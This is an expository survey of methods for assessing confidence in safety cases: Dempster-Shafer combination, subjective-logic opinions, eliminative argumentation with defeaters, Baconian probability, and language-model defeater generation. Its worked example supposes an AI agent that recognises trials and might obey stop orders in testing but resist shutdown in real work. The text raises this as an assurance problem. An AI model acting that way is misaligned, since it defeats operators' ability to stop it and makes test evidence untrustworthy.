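| Dubois and Prade's disjunctive rule | assume only that at least one source is right | "meningitis or concussion" 0.9801 | 0.56 |
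| Averaging | take the mean of the masses | meningitis 0.495, concussion 0.495, tumour 0.01 | 0.75 |

The doctors' disagreement is extreme, but the two sources in the last column mostly agree, and the rules' answers still range from 0.56 to 0.93. Bloomfield and Rushby take the number of competing rules as a sign that nobody has settled how to apply the theory.

Ayoub, Chang and colleagues (2013) use Dempster's rule for safety cases in *Assessing the Overall Sufficiency of Safety Arguments*. They say in one line that they avoid Zadeh's problem because their three categories (sufficient, insufficient and uncommitted) are not independent. A better reason is that a safety claim has only two answers, so two opposed experts have no third answer to agree on by accident. If one assessor gives (0.99, 0.01, 0) and the other (0.01, 0.99, 0), the rule returns (0.5, 0.5, 0). That is a sensible balance,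 but it is indistinguishable from the opinion of two assessors who both found the evidence mixed. Only the discarded K, 0.98 here, would show the disagreement.

### The opinion triangle

Jøsang (2001), in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, expressed the three masses as belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and drew each opinion as a point in a triangle. The bottom corners represent certainty that the claim is true and certainty that it is false, and the top corner represents complete ignorance. Uncertainty increases with height, starting from zero along the bottom edge, where points correspond to ordinary probabilities.

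To turn an opinion back into one probability, Jøsang adds a share of the uncertainty to the belief:

expected probability = belief + base rate × uncertainty

The base rate is the probability the assessor would use with no evidence. In Jøsang's example, belief is 0.40, disbelief 0.10, uncertainty 0.50 and the base rate 0.60, so the expected probability is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.70. With a base rate of 0.5, both valves again have an expected probability of 0.5, so reporting only that number loses the distinction the method was meant to preserve.

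Opinions can also be calculated from counts of observations. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard conversion in which r favourable and s unfavourable observations give a belief of r ÷ (r + s + 2), a disbelief of s ÷ (r + s + 2) and an uncertainty of 2 ÷ (r + s + 2). Fifty observations of each kind give (0.49, 0.49, 0.02), and no observations give (0, 0, 1).

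On this scale, the opinion (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) is equivalent to 16 favourable and 2 unfavourable observations, and (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) to 7 and 1. For independent sources, Herd and colleagues use *cumulative fusion*, which adds the counts to get 23 and 3, or (0.82, 0.11, 0.07). For sources that share evidence, they use *averaging fusion*, which averages the counts and gives (0.77, 0.10, 0.13). Dempster's rule lowered disbelief below the 0.1 that both sources reported, but neither of these methods does. An assessor has to know whether the evidence is more like repeated observations of how often something works, which suit cumulative fusion, or separate witnesses to a single fact, which suit Dempster's rule. It is also hard to say how many observations a formal proof or a design review is worth.

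Herd and colleagues apply these opinions to a whole argument, giving one to every claim, item of evidence and assumption. Each step between them gets two opinions about the conclusion, one assuming the premise is true and one assuming it is false.

### From assessors' opinions to the top claim

Ayoub and colleagues ask a reviewer to judge separately how far each item of evidence is sufficient for its claim and how far it is insufficient. They hope that looking for reasons to reject the evidence will counteract confirmation bias. They cite the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft. Its writers and reviewers assumed from past success that the Nimrod was safe, and missed the design flaws that led to the loss of one in 2006.

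Software then works upward through the argument, combining the support for each claim. It uses Dempster's rule when two items each support the whole claim, and a weighted average when they support different parts. For example, if a proof covers three safety requirements and testing covers the other seven, the weights are 3 and 7. When the items partly overlap, the reviewer divides the claim into pieces, and the software applies Dempster's rule to the shared piece before averaging. It treats any unsupported part of the claim as uncommitted.

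Their worked example has three listed hazards, of which the argument addresses two:

| Step | Sufficient | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard 1: a formal proof | 0.800 | 0.100 |
| Hazard 2: fault analysis (0.7, 0.1) and tests (0.5, 0.2), by Dempster's rule | 0.815 | 0.111 |
| Hazard 2, if its justification covers only 80% of cases | 0.652 | 0.089 |
| Average of the two hazards | 0.726 | 0.094 |
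| The third listed hazard has no support: multiply by 2/3 | 0.484 | 0.063 |
| 30% of the claim concerns hazards in combination, which nobody examined: multiply by 0.7 | 0.339 | 0.044 |
| The reviewer thinks three more hazards are missing from the list: multiply by 1/2 | 0.169 | 0.022 |

The uncommitted mass is now 0.809, and Ayoub and colleagues expect that a reviewer would reject the argument. The method handles an incomplete hazard list much better than the network pattern that left an assessor 86% confident. But the reviewer has to say how many hazards are missing, and a reviewer who knew that could usually name them. Ayoub and colleagues leave uncertainty about that number to future work. They also consider the assumption of independent evidence a main limitation, since many safety arguments violate it.

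Cyra and Górski, whose method Graydon and Holloway reconstruct, ask assessors for a decision and their confidence in it. The decision has four grades, from rejectable (0) through opposable (1/3) and tolerable (2/3) to acceptable (1). Confidence has six, from none (0) to "for sure" (1). Belief is the confidence multiplied by the decision, and disbelief is the confidence multiplied by one minus the decision. "With high confidence tolerable" therefore gives a belief of 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, a disbelief of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.4. Cyra and Górski then apply an adjustment that they fitted to the judgements of 31 students.

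They take a weighted average of the beliefs in the premises if each premise covers part of the conclusion, and multiply those beliefs if the conclusion needs every premise. They then multiply the result by belief in the warrant, the general rule that links the premises to the conclusion, so an assessor who doubts the warrant can't be very confident in the conclusion, however good the evidence is.

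The third approach comes from LAAS-CNRS, a laboratory in Toulouse. In 2015, Guiochet and colleagues began by setting disbelief to zero, reasoning that a safety case contains nothing its authors believe to be false, so everything that is not confidence is uncertainty. This keeps the formulas simple, but an assessor can no longer distinguish adverse evidence from missing evidence. LAAS-CNRS's *Safety arguments and confidence quantification* describes the next stage, Wang's doctoral work, which used all three quantities: confidence, disbelief and uncertainty. *Safety Case Confidence Propagation Based on Dempster-Shafer theory* (Wang, Guiochet and colleagues, 2019) derived formulas for arguments with any number of premises. It checked them with a sensitivity analysis, which can show how strongly each input affects the result but not whether the result is correct.

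In the version by Idmessaoud and colleagues, which Diemert and Weber summarize, assessors judge separately how strongly a premise would support the conclusion if true and how strongly it would count against the conclusion if false. Suppose assessors hold an opinion of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) that a proof of the pump's software is correct. A correct proof would be strong evidence that the software works (0.9), but a faulty proof would be only weak evidence that it doesn't (0.2). By Dempster's rule, belief in the conclusion is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and disbelief is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, which leaves 0.26 uncommitted. A faulty proof therefore produces mostly uncertainty, as it should.

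For a claim with n premises, this method needs 2n + 3 judgements, compared with n + 2 in Hobbs and Lloyd's Bayesian method, and for each item of evidence it needs two instead of one. Diemert and Weber estimate, using assumed rather than measured times, that an argument with about 350 entries would take 26 hours, against 14 for the Bayesian method. About 11 of the 12 extra hours come from allowing five more minutes per item of evidence for the second judgement. That is probably too much, because an assessor who has just reviewed the evidence can give both figures together.

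In *Confidence assessment in safety argument structure*, Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet (2024) improved the method for turning experts' opinions into numbers and developed a purely qualitative alternative.

### Weak evidence among many hazards

Graydon and Holloway tested Ayoub's method by extending its example to 21 hazards with equal weights. A formal proof covers each of the first 20, and the fault analysis and tests cover the last. They then weakened the evidence in two ways. In one variant, engineers had typed the wrong premises into the software that checked the proof for hazard 20, so the proof was almost worthless. In the other, all the proofs were sound, but operating records showed hazard 21 occurring far more often than the claim allowed.

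| Variant | Sufficient | Insufficient | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 hazards well supported | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| Near-worthless proof for hazard 20 | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| Adverse operating history for hazard 21 | 0.777 | 0.127 | 0.096 |

Ayoub and colleagues set no pass mark, but they expected a reviewer to reject their own example because its uncommitted mass was too high relative to sufficiency. All three variants pass that test. The system with a record of dangerous failures even scores slightly higher than the one with the faulty proof.

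Averaging causes this problem, as it did with Denney's pitot probe. With 21 equal weights, evidence about one hazard can lower the average by at most about 0.04, but the top claim is false if engineers have left even one hazard unaddressed.

Dempster's rule also weakens the effect of the adverse history. The opinion based on the records alone is (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), but combining it with the earlier fault analysis and tests still gives a sufficiency of 0.326 for hazard 21. If the records are accurate, the claim about how often the hazard occurs is false, and the earlier predictions should no longer count in its favour.

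Ayoub and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They thought that if one premise could defeat the argument, a reviewer could check it directly and, if it was false, reject the argument without any calculation. But the example has 21 such premises, one for each hazard, so the reviewer would have to check them all and could not rely on the final figure. Bloomfield and Rushby require a similar check, in which assessors resolve counterevidence before they calculate anything.

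Cyra and Górski's multiplication has the opposite fault. Graydon and Holloway tested it on a system with 20 hazards. Assessors were certain that 4 were under control, had very high confidence about 13 and had high confidence about 3. The result was "very low confidence" that the system was safe. A second system, with 19 hazards certainly under control and almost no evidence about the last, got the same grade. Any pass mark that excluded the second system would also exclude the first, which had reasonable evidence about every hazard.

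Graydon and Holloway think it implausible that small doubts should add up to such a large one, but they can if they are independent. An assessor who is 95% sure that each of 20 hazards is under control should then be only 36% sure that all of them are. But one mistaken assumption might cause many of the doubts, in which case multiplying the confidences overstates the total doubt. The identical grades are a more serious problem, because an engineer needs to know whether to look for one large gap or many small ones.

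The only reason Graydon and Holloway offer no counterexample to the 2015 Toulouse method is that they found no worked example in the paper to build one from.

### Splitting and merging hazards

The number of hazards in a safety case depends partly on how the analyst chooses to list them. For the pump, an analyst might list "air in the line" once, or list an empty fluid bag and a loose connector separately. Graydon and Holloway took the variant with the botched proof and merged hazards 1 to 19 into one, leaving the system and the evidence unchanged. They report that sufficiency dropped from 0.765 to 0.079, which made an acceptable argument unacceptable.

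The 0.079 appears to be an arithmetical mistake. The three remaining hazards score 0.8, 0.05 and 0.815, which add up to 1.665, and dividing that by 21 gives 0.079. Equal weights now require dividing by three, which gives 0.555, with 0.370 insufficient and 0.075 uncommitted. Because so little is uncommitted, the argument would still pass the informal test. The objection is weaker than the published figure suggests, but a change of labels still lowers the result by 0.21.

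Bloomfield and Rushby restate the problem with a simple average. Two subclaims with confidence of 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If an analyst replaces the first with ten smaller subclaims, each at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. They call the example contrived. They think an argument of this type divides naturally into parts, so the division is unlikely to be arbitrary, and confidence in the parts would change with the division. If engineers split a test campaign into ten, for example, each small campaign would justify less confidence than the whole.

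To keep the average at 72.5%, confidence in each of the ten parts would have to fall to 74.75%. That could happen if engineers divided the evidence and used each tenth to support the original claim, but not if they divided a hazard. An assessor who is 95% sure that the pump never overdoses a patient at any of ten flow rates must be at least 95% sure about each rate separately, because the claim about all ten is true only if it holds for each one. The average is then at least 90.9%, so their reply does not answer the objection. The reply would work better for a method that multiplies. If the doubts about the ten rates were independent and equal, confidence in each would be about 99.5%, and the product would still be 95%.

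A better answer is to change the weights. If the original hazard had half the total weight, its ten parts should share that half, a twentieth each. The result is then 10 × 0.05 × 95% + 0.5 × 50% = 72.5%, the same as before, however finely the analyst divides the hazard. Both Ayoub's formula and Bloomfield and Rushby's allow unequal weights. Graydon and Holloway concede that equal weights may cause the effect, but point out that the methods' developers used them in every hazard example and gave no other guidance.

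The same correction works for the 21 hazards. If the merged hazard keeps the combined weight of the 19 hazards it replaced, sufficiency stays at 0.765. The score no longer depends on how the analyst lists the hazards, but it is still high enough for a system to pass with almost no evidence that hazard 20 is under control.

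## Eliminative argumentation and defeaters

An average score can hide a single hazard that nobody has dealt with. Eliminative argumentation replaces the score with a list of defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false. Engineers write down every defeater they can think of and try to rule each one out. Any that they can't rule out stay visible in the argument.

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed eliminative argumentation at the Software Engineering Institute, a US government-funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The method draws on Francis Bacon's 1620 proposal to establish a scientific theory by refuting the reasons it might be false. In *Eliminative Induction* (2013), they apply this idea to engineering, arguing that confidence in a claim grows as engineers identify reasons to doubt it and eliminate them.

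In eliminative argumentation, a successful test adds confidence only if someone can say which doubt it removes. Goodenough and colleagues imagine a program with four blocks of code and a kind of error that causes a failure every time its block runs. A successful test that runs three of the blocks rules out such an error in those three. Repeating the test rules out nothing further, so it adds no confidence.

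### Three kinds of defeater

An argument has a claim, some evidence, and an often unstated rule for inferring the claim from the evidence. Any of the three can be wrong. Goodenough and colleagues illustrate this with an argument, adapted from Toulmin, that Harry is a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda.

- A *rebutting* defeater is a reason why the claim is false. Harry has renounced his citizenship.
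- An *undermining* defeater is a reason why the evidence is wrong. Harry was actually born in London.
- An *undercutting* defeater is a circumstance in which the evidence is right but the claim doesn't follow from it. Harry's parents were both foreigners who had not legally settled in Bermuda.

Only the first shows that Harry is not a British citizen. In the other two cases he may still be one for some other reason, but his birth in Bermuda is no longer grounds for thinking so.

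Goodenough and colleagues write the general form of an argument as "if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …", where E is the evidence, C is the claim, and R, S and T are defeaters. They end the list with dots because nobody ever knows all the defeaters.

### A worked argument: the agent stops when told to

Suppose a company has built an AI agent that carries out long tasks on a computer, such as reorganising a database. The steps in this invented example follow the method.

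The engineers first make the claim precise enough to be disproved. They replace "the agent stops when told to" with "after an authorised operator sends a stop order, the agent starts no new action". Their evidence is 500 trials in which an operator sent the order partway through a task. According to the log, the agent stopped every time. They then write out the rule that connects the evidence to the claim: if the agent stopped in every trial, it will stop when told to in real use.

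Next they look for defeaters. By convention, rebutting and undercutting defeaters begin with "unless" and undermining ones with "but".

| Kind | Defeater | What would eliminate it |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | Unless the agent misses an order that arrives while it is waiting for another program to finish | A design in which the order interrupts the wait, and trials that send the order at that moment |
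| Undermining | But the log records "stopped" as soon as the order arrives, whether or not the agent obeys | A comparison with the operating system's own record of what the agent did after each order |
| Undercutting | Unless the agent can tell a trial from real work, and would behave differently in real work | Evidence that the agent cannot tell them apart, or that its response to the order does not depend on the difference |

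The new evidence has to be questioned in the same way. The operating system's record might omit actions the agent took on other machines, for example, so someone has to check the network traffic too. In principle this questioning could continue forever, but Goodenough and colleagues stop when a point is so obvious that no further doubt about it is credible.

Another 5,000 trials of the same kind would eliminate none of the three defeaters. They would help address a different doubt, that failures are too rare to show up in 500 trials, but only if someone had listed it as a defeater.

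The first two defeaters are ordinary engineering problems, but the third is much harder. The company could send stop orders during real work, but the agent might obey those and still resist later if stopping would interfere with something it was trying to achieve. If the engineers find no better evidence, the defeater stays in the argument, and whoever approves the agent must decide whether to accept it.

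### Defeaters of defeaters

A defeater can also be mistaken. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) treats each defeater as a claim with its own supporting argument, which people can attack with further defeaters. Suppose a reviewer points to a line of code as proof that the log records "stopped" too early. An engineer might reply that the line comes from an old version, and that the version used in the trials waited for the agent to stop before recording it. This reply attacks the support for the reviewer's defeater, whereas insisting that the log is accurate would only restate the original position.

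Bloomfield and colleagues assess each claim as true, false or unsupported. A defeater that nobody has investigated yet makes the claim it challenges unsupported, along with every claim higher up that depends on it. One open question about the log is therefore enough to stop the whole case from being complete. Investigation can then end in several ways:

- *Refuted*: the defeater was wrong. The argument stands, and the defeater remains as a comment for later readers who may have the same worry.
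- *Sustained*: the defeater was right. The engineers have to change the argument, and perhaps the system, after which they mark the defeater as *addressed*.
- *Accepted*: the engineers leave the defeater in place and justify in writing why the risk is tolerable, considering both its likelihood and its impact. This is a residual doubt.

Goodenough and colleagues used "residual doubt" more loosely in 2013, to mean any defeater that engineers had not eliminated. In one of their examples, the claim is that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous, and the evidence is a design review and a set of logs with no user errors. They list six specific doubts about this evidence and eliminate four. The remaining doubts are that the people in the trials may have been unlike real users, and that the trial conditions may have been unlike those in real use. They score the result as four out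 of six, but they are more interested in which two doubts remain.

### Use at BlackBerry QNX and CERN

BlackBerry QNX replaced its Bayesian networks with eliminative argumentation in 2018. The new method exposed more than twenty problems that had been missed. Hobbs thinks this was partly because asking engineers for exceptions let them mention things that had long bothered them but had never seemed serious enough to report.

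The engineers eliminated most of the doubts they raised, but some turned out to be justified. The company was sometimes late in sending customers its list of safety-related bugs. Its fault-injection tests, which deliberately corrupt a running system to see how it responds, did not fully represent the random errors that occur in the field. Some problems took time to fix, and the company had to submit thirteen requests to its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, each with a plan to correct the problem.

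The most detailed published example concerns the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator. A single beam has about as much energy as an aircraft carrier moving at 12 knots. If a beam becomes unstable, a protection system has to divert it into a block of graphite within 400 microseconds. In *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, Viger, Joyce and colleagues (2025) describe how four people wrote an eliminative argument for the protection system from public documents. It took them 91.9 working days, including time spent learning how the system works.

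| Type of entry | Number |
|---|---|
| Claims | 146 |
| Defeaters | 105 |
| Evidence | 70 |
| Strategies (how a claim breaks down into parts) | 32 |
| Inference rules | 29 |
| Context | 26 |
| Assumptions | 1 |
| Markers: complete | 73 |
| Markers: undeveloped | 15 |
| Markers: residual | 9 |
| **Total** | **506** |

One claim is that the system passes on a request to remove the beam in less than 100 microseconds. A possible defeater is that damage to the transmission line could block the request. The evidence against this defeater is that the line carries a continuous signal while the collider is safe to run. The system treats the loss of that signal as a request to remove the beam, so damage to the line triggers the beam's removal.

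The proportions are not unusual. Diemert and Weber list six published arguments, including this one, with between 45 and 153 defeaters each. Five report between 7 and 37 residual doubts each.

Three senior CERN experts who reviewed the argument agreed that ten of the defeaters were relevant and that the public documents did not deal with them in detail. The earlier *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large* (Millet, Diemert and colleagues, 2023) describes ten defeaters as exposing unmitigated risks in the protection system. The later wording is safer, since a risk that is missing from the public documents may still have a safeguard in the machine. Nobody wrote a conventional safety case for the same system, so it is hard to know how many of the ten an ordinary review would have found.

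### Does eliminating a doubt raise confidence or restore it?

Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, defines confidence as "absence of doubt", so confidence increases as engineers eliminate doubts. Under Bloomfield and colleagues' rules, by contrast, once engineers have refuted a defeater, they assess the case as if nobody had raised that defeater.

Ruling out a defeater can raise confidence or only restore it, depending on whether the assessor had already allowed for it. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the agent stops when told to. A colleague then asks whether it might miss an order while waiting for another program, and the engineers show that it does not. If the assessor's 10% doubt already included 3 percentage points for this possibility, ruling it out raises confidence to 90 ÷ 97, or 92.8%. If the assessor had never thought of it, confidence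 falls when the colleague raises it and returns to 90% after the check, though the assessor now has better grounds for that figure.

Confidence could even end up lower, because an assessor who learns of several obvious problems in one afternoon may reasonably suspect that others remain after the engineers have fixed those. The twenty problems QNX found are a good reason to trust the 2018 safety case more than the earlier ones, but they also show that a case can satisfy auditors six times with that many problems in it.

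Bloomfield and colleagues want confidence to be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible new information would overturn it. They value the search for defeaters because a long record of refuted defeaters is some evidence of indefeasibility. But their rules for assessing the argument give that record no weight.

### Is the list complete?

Goodenough and colleagues accept that engineers will never identify every defeater, just as they will never identify every hazard. One defeater in their keypad argument is that the engineers may have overlooked a design error. In *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023) concede that listing doubts only replaces the question of whether the subclaims fully support the claim with the question of whether the list is complete. They suggest arguing that experienced people searched systematically, and accepting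 that some doubt will remain.

Bloomfield and colleagues allow an "exact" defeater, which is the direct opposite of a claim. For example, to show that a newly installed light works, an electrician can try to refute "the light is faulty" by ruling out a bad bulb, a bad switch and bad wiring. But under Bloomfield and colleagues' rules, ruling out all three makes "the light is faulty" unsupported, not false, so the claim that the light works is unsupported too. This caution is justified because the light could have a fault that isn't on the list. The electrician also needs to show that these are the only possible faults, just as a conventional safety case needs a side-claim of this kind about its hazards. Eliminative argumentation helps people remember to include that side-claim, but doesn't make it easier to prove.

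The CERN review is the closest thing to a measurement of how many relevant defeaters a team finds. Viger and colleagues calculate that their team identified 102 of 108, or 94%. Of the six it missed, the team had listed two but wrongly dismissed them as irrelevant, and three were in the argument as ordinary claims. The experts added only one that was entirely new.

This is encouraging, but the 108 are only the defeaters that somebody noticed. The experts were also commenting on a finished argument, and reading it first may have kept them from thinking of defeaters they would have listed on their own. Viger and colleagues expect lower figures for systems that are less mature and less well documented.

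Millet and colleagues tracked how quickly the team added defeaters, as a sign of how well it understood the collider. A falling rate could mean either that the list is nearly complete or that the team has run out of ideas.

### Searching for defeaters with language models

Language models are an easy source of further defeaters. In an early test on two systems, *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) found that models could produce both defeaters that people had already identified and plausible new ones.

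*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) reports a larger evaluation. A model generated 171 defeaters for the CERN argument and one about adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. Three reviewers checked whether each defeater specified what was wrong, where in the argument, and why. About 52% were concrete on all three points, and about 5% could not be fixed. In a separate study, eight practitioners used the tool on safety cases and adopted about 32% of its suggestions. People alone found about 23% of the defeaters in that study, and the model alone found about 30%.

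These last two figures allow a rough estimate of how many defeaters both people and the model missed, with a method ecologists use to count animals. If both found the remaining 47%, people found 70% of the combined list and the model found 77%. The model therefore found about two-thirds (47 ÷ 70) of the defeaters that people found. If it found the same share of all defeaters, the true total is 77 ÷ 0.67, or about 115 for every 100 on the combined list, so about one in eight is still missing. The missing share is probably higher, because the calculation assumes that every defeater is equally easy to find and that the two searches were independent. Obvious defeaters turn up in both searches, which makes the combined list look more complete than it is.

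Viger argues that using language models to suggest defeaters is relatively safe, because a mistake creates false doubt rather than false confidence. That is true of each suggestion, but engineers given a long machine-made list could conclude that they no longer need to search for defeaters themselves. Graydon and Lehman (2025) consider the thinking the hard part, and in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* they worry that automation will tempt people to take shortcuts with it.

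Graydon and Lehman surveyed 14 works on language models and safety arguments, six of them about generating defeaters, and concluded that none had shown the idea to be effective. In one study, a model given 58 statements from an argument about the collider fully matched more than half of the defeaters that people had written. But researchers often tested models on examples published before the models' training ended, so a model may have been repeating its training data. Many of the examples were also small and academic. Graydon and Lehman add that ordinary hazard analysis should find some of the published "defeaters" anyway, such as a power failure, and that a checklist of common defeaters might help people just as much.

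According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), the earlier studies of defeater search all used models from OpenAI's GPT series. Much more capable models have appeared since, so the percentages probably understate what current models can find.

Even with a better model, it would still be unclear how to judge the results. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, compared the marks that two human reviewers had given Viger's defeaters. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

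| Part of the defeater | Cruise control | CERN |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Where in the argument | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Why it matters | −0.02 | 0.15 |

The reviewers gave the same mark in 42 of 75 cases when judging why the cruise-control defeaters mattered, slightly fewer than chance would predict. Rohlinger and colleagues then trained software to do the marking, using the defeaters on which the reviewers had agreed. It achieved an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 would mean no errors. The software is more consistent than people, but it was trained on the easier cases, and the disputed ones have no agreed answer to check it against.

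The marks also measure how clearly a defeater is written, not whether it matters. One generated defeater was that the collider relies entirely on its beam-loss monitors to detect a dangerous loss. It received full marks for what and where. Yet Viger and colleagues describe the monitors as an extra layer of protection, because the system has about 200 connections to other equipment and can remove the beam when any of it enters an unsafe state, before the monitors detect a loss.

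## Baconian probability

When engineers had eliminated four of the six defeaters in the keypad argument, Goodenough and colleagues wrote the result as 4|6 and called it a Baconian probability. They took the term from the Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who graded scientific hypotheses by the severity of the tests they had passed, in books published in 1970 and 1977. Cohen's grades were ranks, like finishing places in a race. Safety researchers replaced the ranks with counts of eliminated defeaters, which are easier to produce but harder to justify.

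### From Bacon's tables to Cohen's tests

In *New Organon* (1620), Bacon complained that people generalise from whatever strikes them first and are slow to test an idea against "remote and heterogeneous instances". His remedy was to collect varied cases in three tables. For heat, the first table lists cases where it occurs, such as sunlight and lightning, the second lists similar cases without heat, and the third lists cases where the amount of heat varies. Whatever explains heat must be present whenever heat is, absent whenever it isn't, and rise and fall with it. Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, notes that Bacon wanted to establish degrees of certainty but never said how to measure them.

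Cohen's *method of relevant variables* is a way to grade them. Each field has a list of relevant variables, the kinds of circumstance that can falsify at least one generalisation in that field. Researchers put the variables most likely to do so first, then design a series of tests, each varying everything the previous test varied plus one more variable.

Cohen illustrated this with Karl von Frisch's experiments on whether bees can tell colours apart. Von Frisch put a transparent source of sugar on blue cardboard and watched whether the bees returned to it. Because they might have been following a smell or a shape, he varied those as well. Suppose the relevant variables are smell, shape and position, in that order. The tests are then:

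1. Use the blue card in normal conditions.
2. Vary the smell.
3. Vary the smell and the shape.
4. Vary the smell, the shape and the position.

The grade i|n means that the hypothesis has passed test i of n but not the next one. As Levi (2008) explains in *Laurence Jonathan Cohen*, a hypothesis that has passed only the first test, in which nothing is varied, gets the lowest positive grade, here 1|4. A hypothesis graded 3|4 has passed every test that one graded 2|4 has passed, plus one more. It is therefore better supported, although the grades don't show by how much.

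Repeating a test that the bees have already passed cannot raise the grade. If they were following the shape of the card, they would still pass the second test a thousand times in a row. Repetition can lower a grade, by showing that an earlier pass was a mistake. According to Schum (2005), in *Thoughts About a Science of Evidence*, repeating one test only makes people surer that its result is reliable.

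### How the grades differ from ordinary probability

In ordinary probability, repeated successes can make a hypothesis more probable. Suppose that before the experiment an assessor thinks it 50% likely that the bees recognise the colour, 30% likely that they follow the smell of the card, and 20% likely that they return by luck, which would produce a success in half of the trials. Bayes' theorem raises the probability of colour to 56% after one successful trial and to 62.5% after ten. More trials of the same kind cannot raise it above 62.5%, because a bee following the smell would pass them too. Ten more successes with the smell removed would raise it to 99.9%.

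Both approaches therefore favour a new kind of test over repeating the same one. The Bayesian calculation also counts the first ten trials as evidence, but it needs a figure for how likely the smell explanation was at the start. Cohen's method needs only a judgement that smell is more likely than shape to mislead.

Ignoring repetition loses information when the claim is about a failure rate. Goodenough and colleagues give the example of a defeater that 15,000 successful tests would eliminate, and say that running 30,000 would add nothing to Baconian confidence. But a system that fails on average once in 5,000 demands has a 5% chance of passing 15,000 tests without a failure, and only a 0.25% chance of passing 30,000. Passing the extra tests is therefore good evidence that the failure rate is lower than one in 5,000.

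For a statistical claim, Cohen separated statistical confidence, which increases with sample size, from the grade, which shows how far the result has held up across different conditions. For the infusion pump, another 15,000 trials with the same unrealistic bubbles would improve only the statistical confidence, while trials with bubbles of many sizes could improve both.

The ordinary probabilities of a claim and its opposite add up to 1, but both can have a Baconian probability of zero if nobody has tested either. A low Baconian probability means that a claim has little support, not that it is probably false.

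The Baconian probability of two claims together is the lower of their two grades. Twenty claims graded 3|4 on the same scale are therefore still 3|4 together, whereas multiplying 20 probabilities makes confidence fall steeply. But 20 half-tested claims also get the same grade as 19 fully tested claims and one half-tested claim, so an engineer cannot tell from the overall grade how much work remains.

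Cohen's rules avoid a puzzle about when to accept a claim. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket is 99.9% likely to lose. Anyone who accepts every claim that is at least 99.9% likely must accept that each ticket will lose, and therefore that no ticket will win, which is false. Under Cohen's rules, "this ticket will lose" and "this ticket will win" both have a Baconian probability of zero, so it is sensible to accept neither.

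### Schum's witness

Cohen graded single inferences. David Schum, who studied how people reason from evidence in law and other fields, extended the grades to chains of them. In Schum's example, a witness testifies that an event happened. To conclude that it did, a court has to take three steps:

- from the testimony to the witness's belief, which depends on whether the witness is truthful;
- from the belief to what the witness's senses recorded, which depends on whether the witness is objective;
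- from what the senses recorded to the event, which depends on how well the witness could observe it.

Each step in the chain has its own list of questions. Suppose a lawyer gets favourable answers to the first four of six questions about truthfulness, the first three of five about objectivity and the first two of four about observation. The total number of unanswered questions grows from two after the first step to four after the second and six after the third. A longer chain therefore tends to give weaker support, as it should.

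In a 1991 version, Schum added up the figures. With one extra point at each step for the benefit of the doubt, the total is (4 + 3 + 2 + 3) out of (6 + 5 + 4 + 3), or 12 out of 18. This looks like arithmetic on Baconian probabilities, although Schum insisted in the same work that they cannot be meaningfully combined by algebra.

Graydon resolves the conflict by keeping the three grades separate. A witness graded 4, 3 and 2 is at least as credible as one graded 3, 3 and 1, provided the lawyer asked both the same questions in the same order. A witness graded 5, 2 and 2 cannot be ranked above or below the first. On this reading, the number of unanswered questions explains why a higher rank reflects more knowledge, but it is not itself a measure of support.

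### From ranks to counts

Goodenough and colleagues replaced Cohen's tests with defeaters. In their version, n is the number of defeaters engineers have identified and i is the number they have eliminated. Graydon points out that this version drops three of Cohen's conditions, which require researchers to design the tests for one class of hypotheses, order them by relevance, and make each test include all the earlier ones.

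Without these conditions, i is a total, and Goodenough and colleagues add up totals from different parts of an argument. In the program with four blocks of code, one successful test eliminates three of the four defeaters about errors in the blocks, and a proof eliminates the one defeater about the inference. Three defeaters about the evidence also remain: the test oracle may be wrong, the test may have used an old version, and the record of which blocks ran may be inaccurate. The total is 4|8.

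That total counts the three block defeaters as eliminated and the doubt about the oracle as open. But if the oracle is wrong, the test did not eliminate those three, so engineers cannot add up the eight defeaters as if they were independent.

Duan and colleagues (2016), whose proposal Graydon also reviews, converted the count into a beta distribution, a curve statisticians use to show what a run of successes and failures implies about an unknown success rate. They treated eliminated defeaters as successes and remaining defeaters as failures. Under this scheme, 8|10 and 16|20 both have an average of 0.8, but the curve for 16|20 is narrower, which means less uncertainty.

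Eliminating 16 of 20 defeaters shows little about whether the other four are true, because defeaters are not repeated trials, though a beta distribution would be sensible for 20 trials of the same valve. By the formulas that Graydon quotes, a case with no remaining defeaters has no curve, because both inputs to a beta distribution must be greater than zero.

### What goes wrong with counts

Suppose the pump's engineers have identified three defeaters and eliminated them all. Their score is 3|3, which Goodenough and colleagues call total confidence. If a colleague then asks whether the battery could catch fire, the score becomes 3|4, although the pump has not changed. An assessor's confidence may reasonably fall. But a second team that built the same pump and never thought about the battery still has 3|3, a better score than the more careful team's.

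In Cohen's method, researchers grade every hypothesis in a field against the same list of variables. If biologists discovered another variable that affects bees, they would regrade every hypothesis about bees against the longer list, so comparisons between the hypotheses would remain fair.

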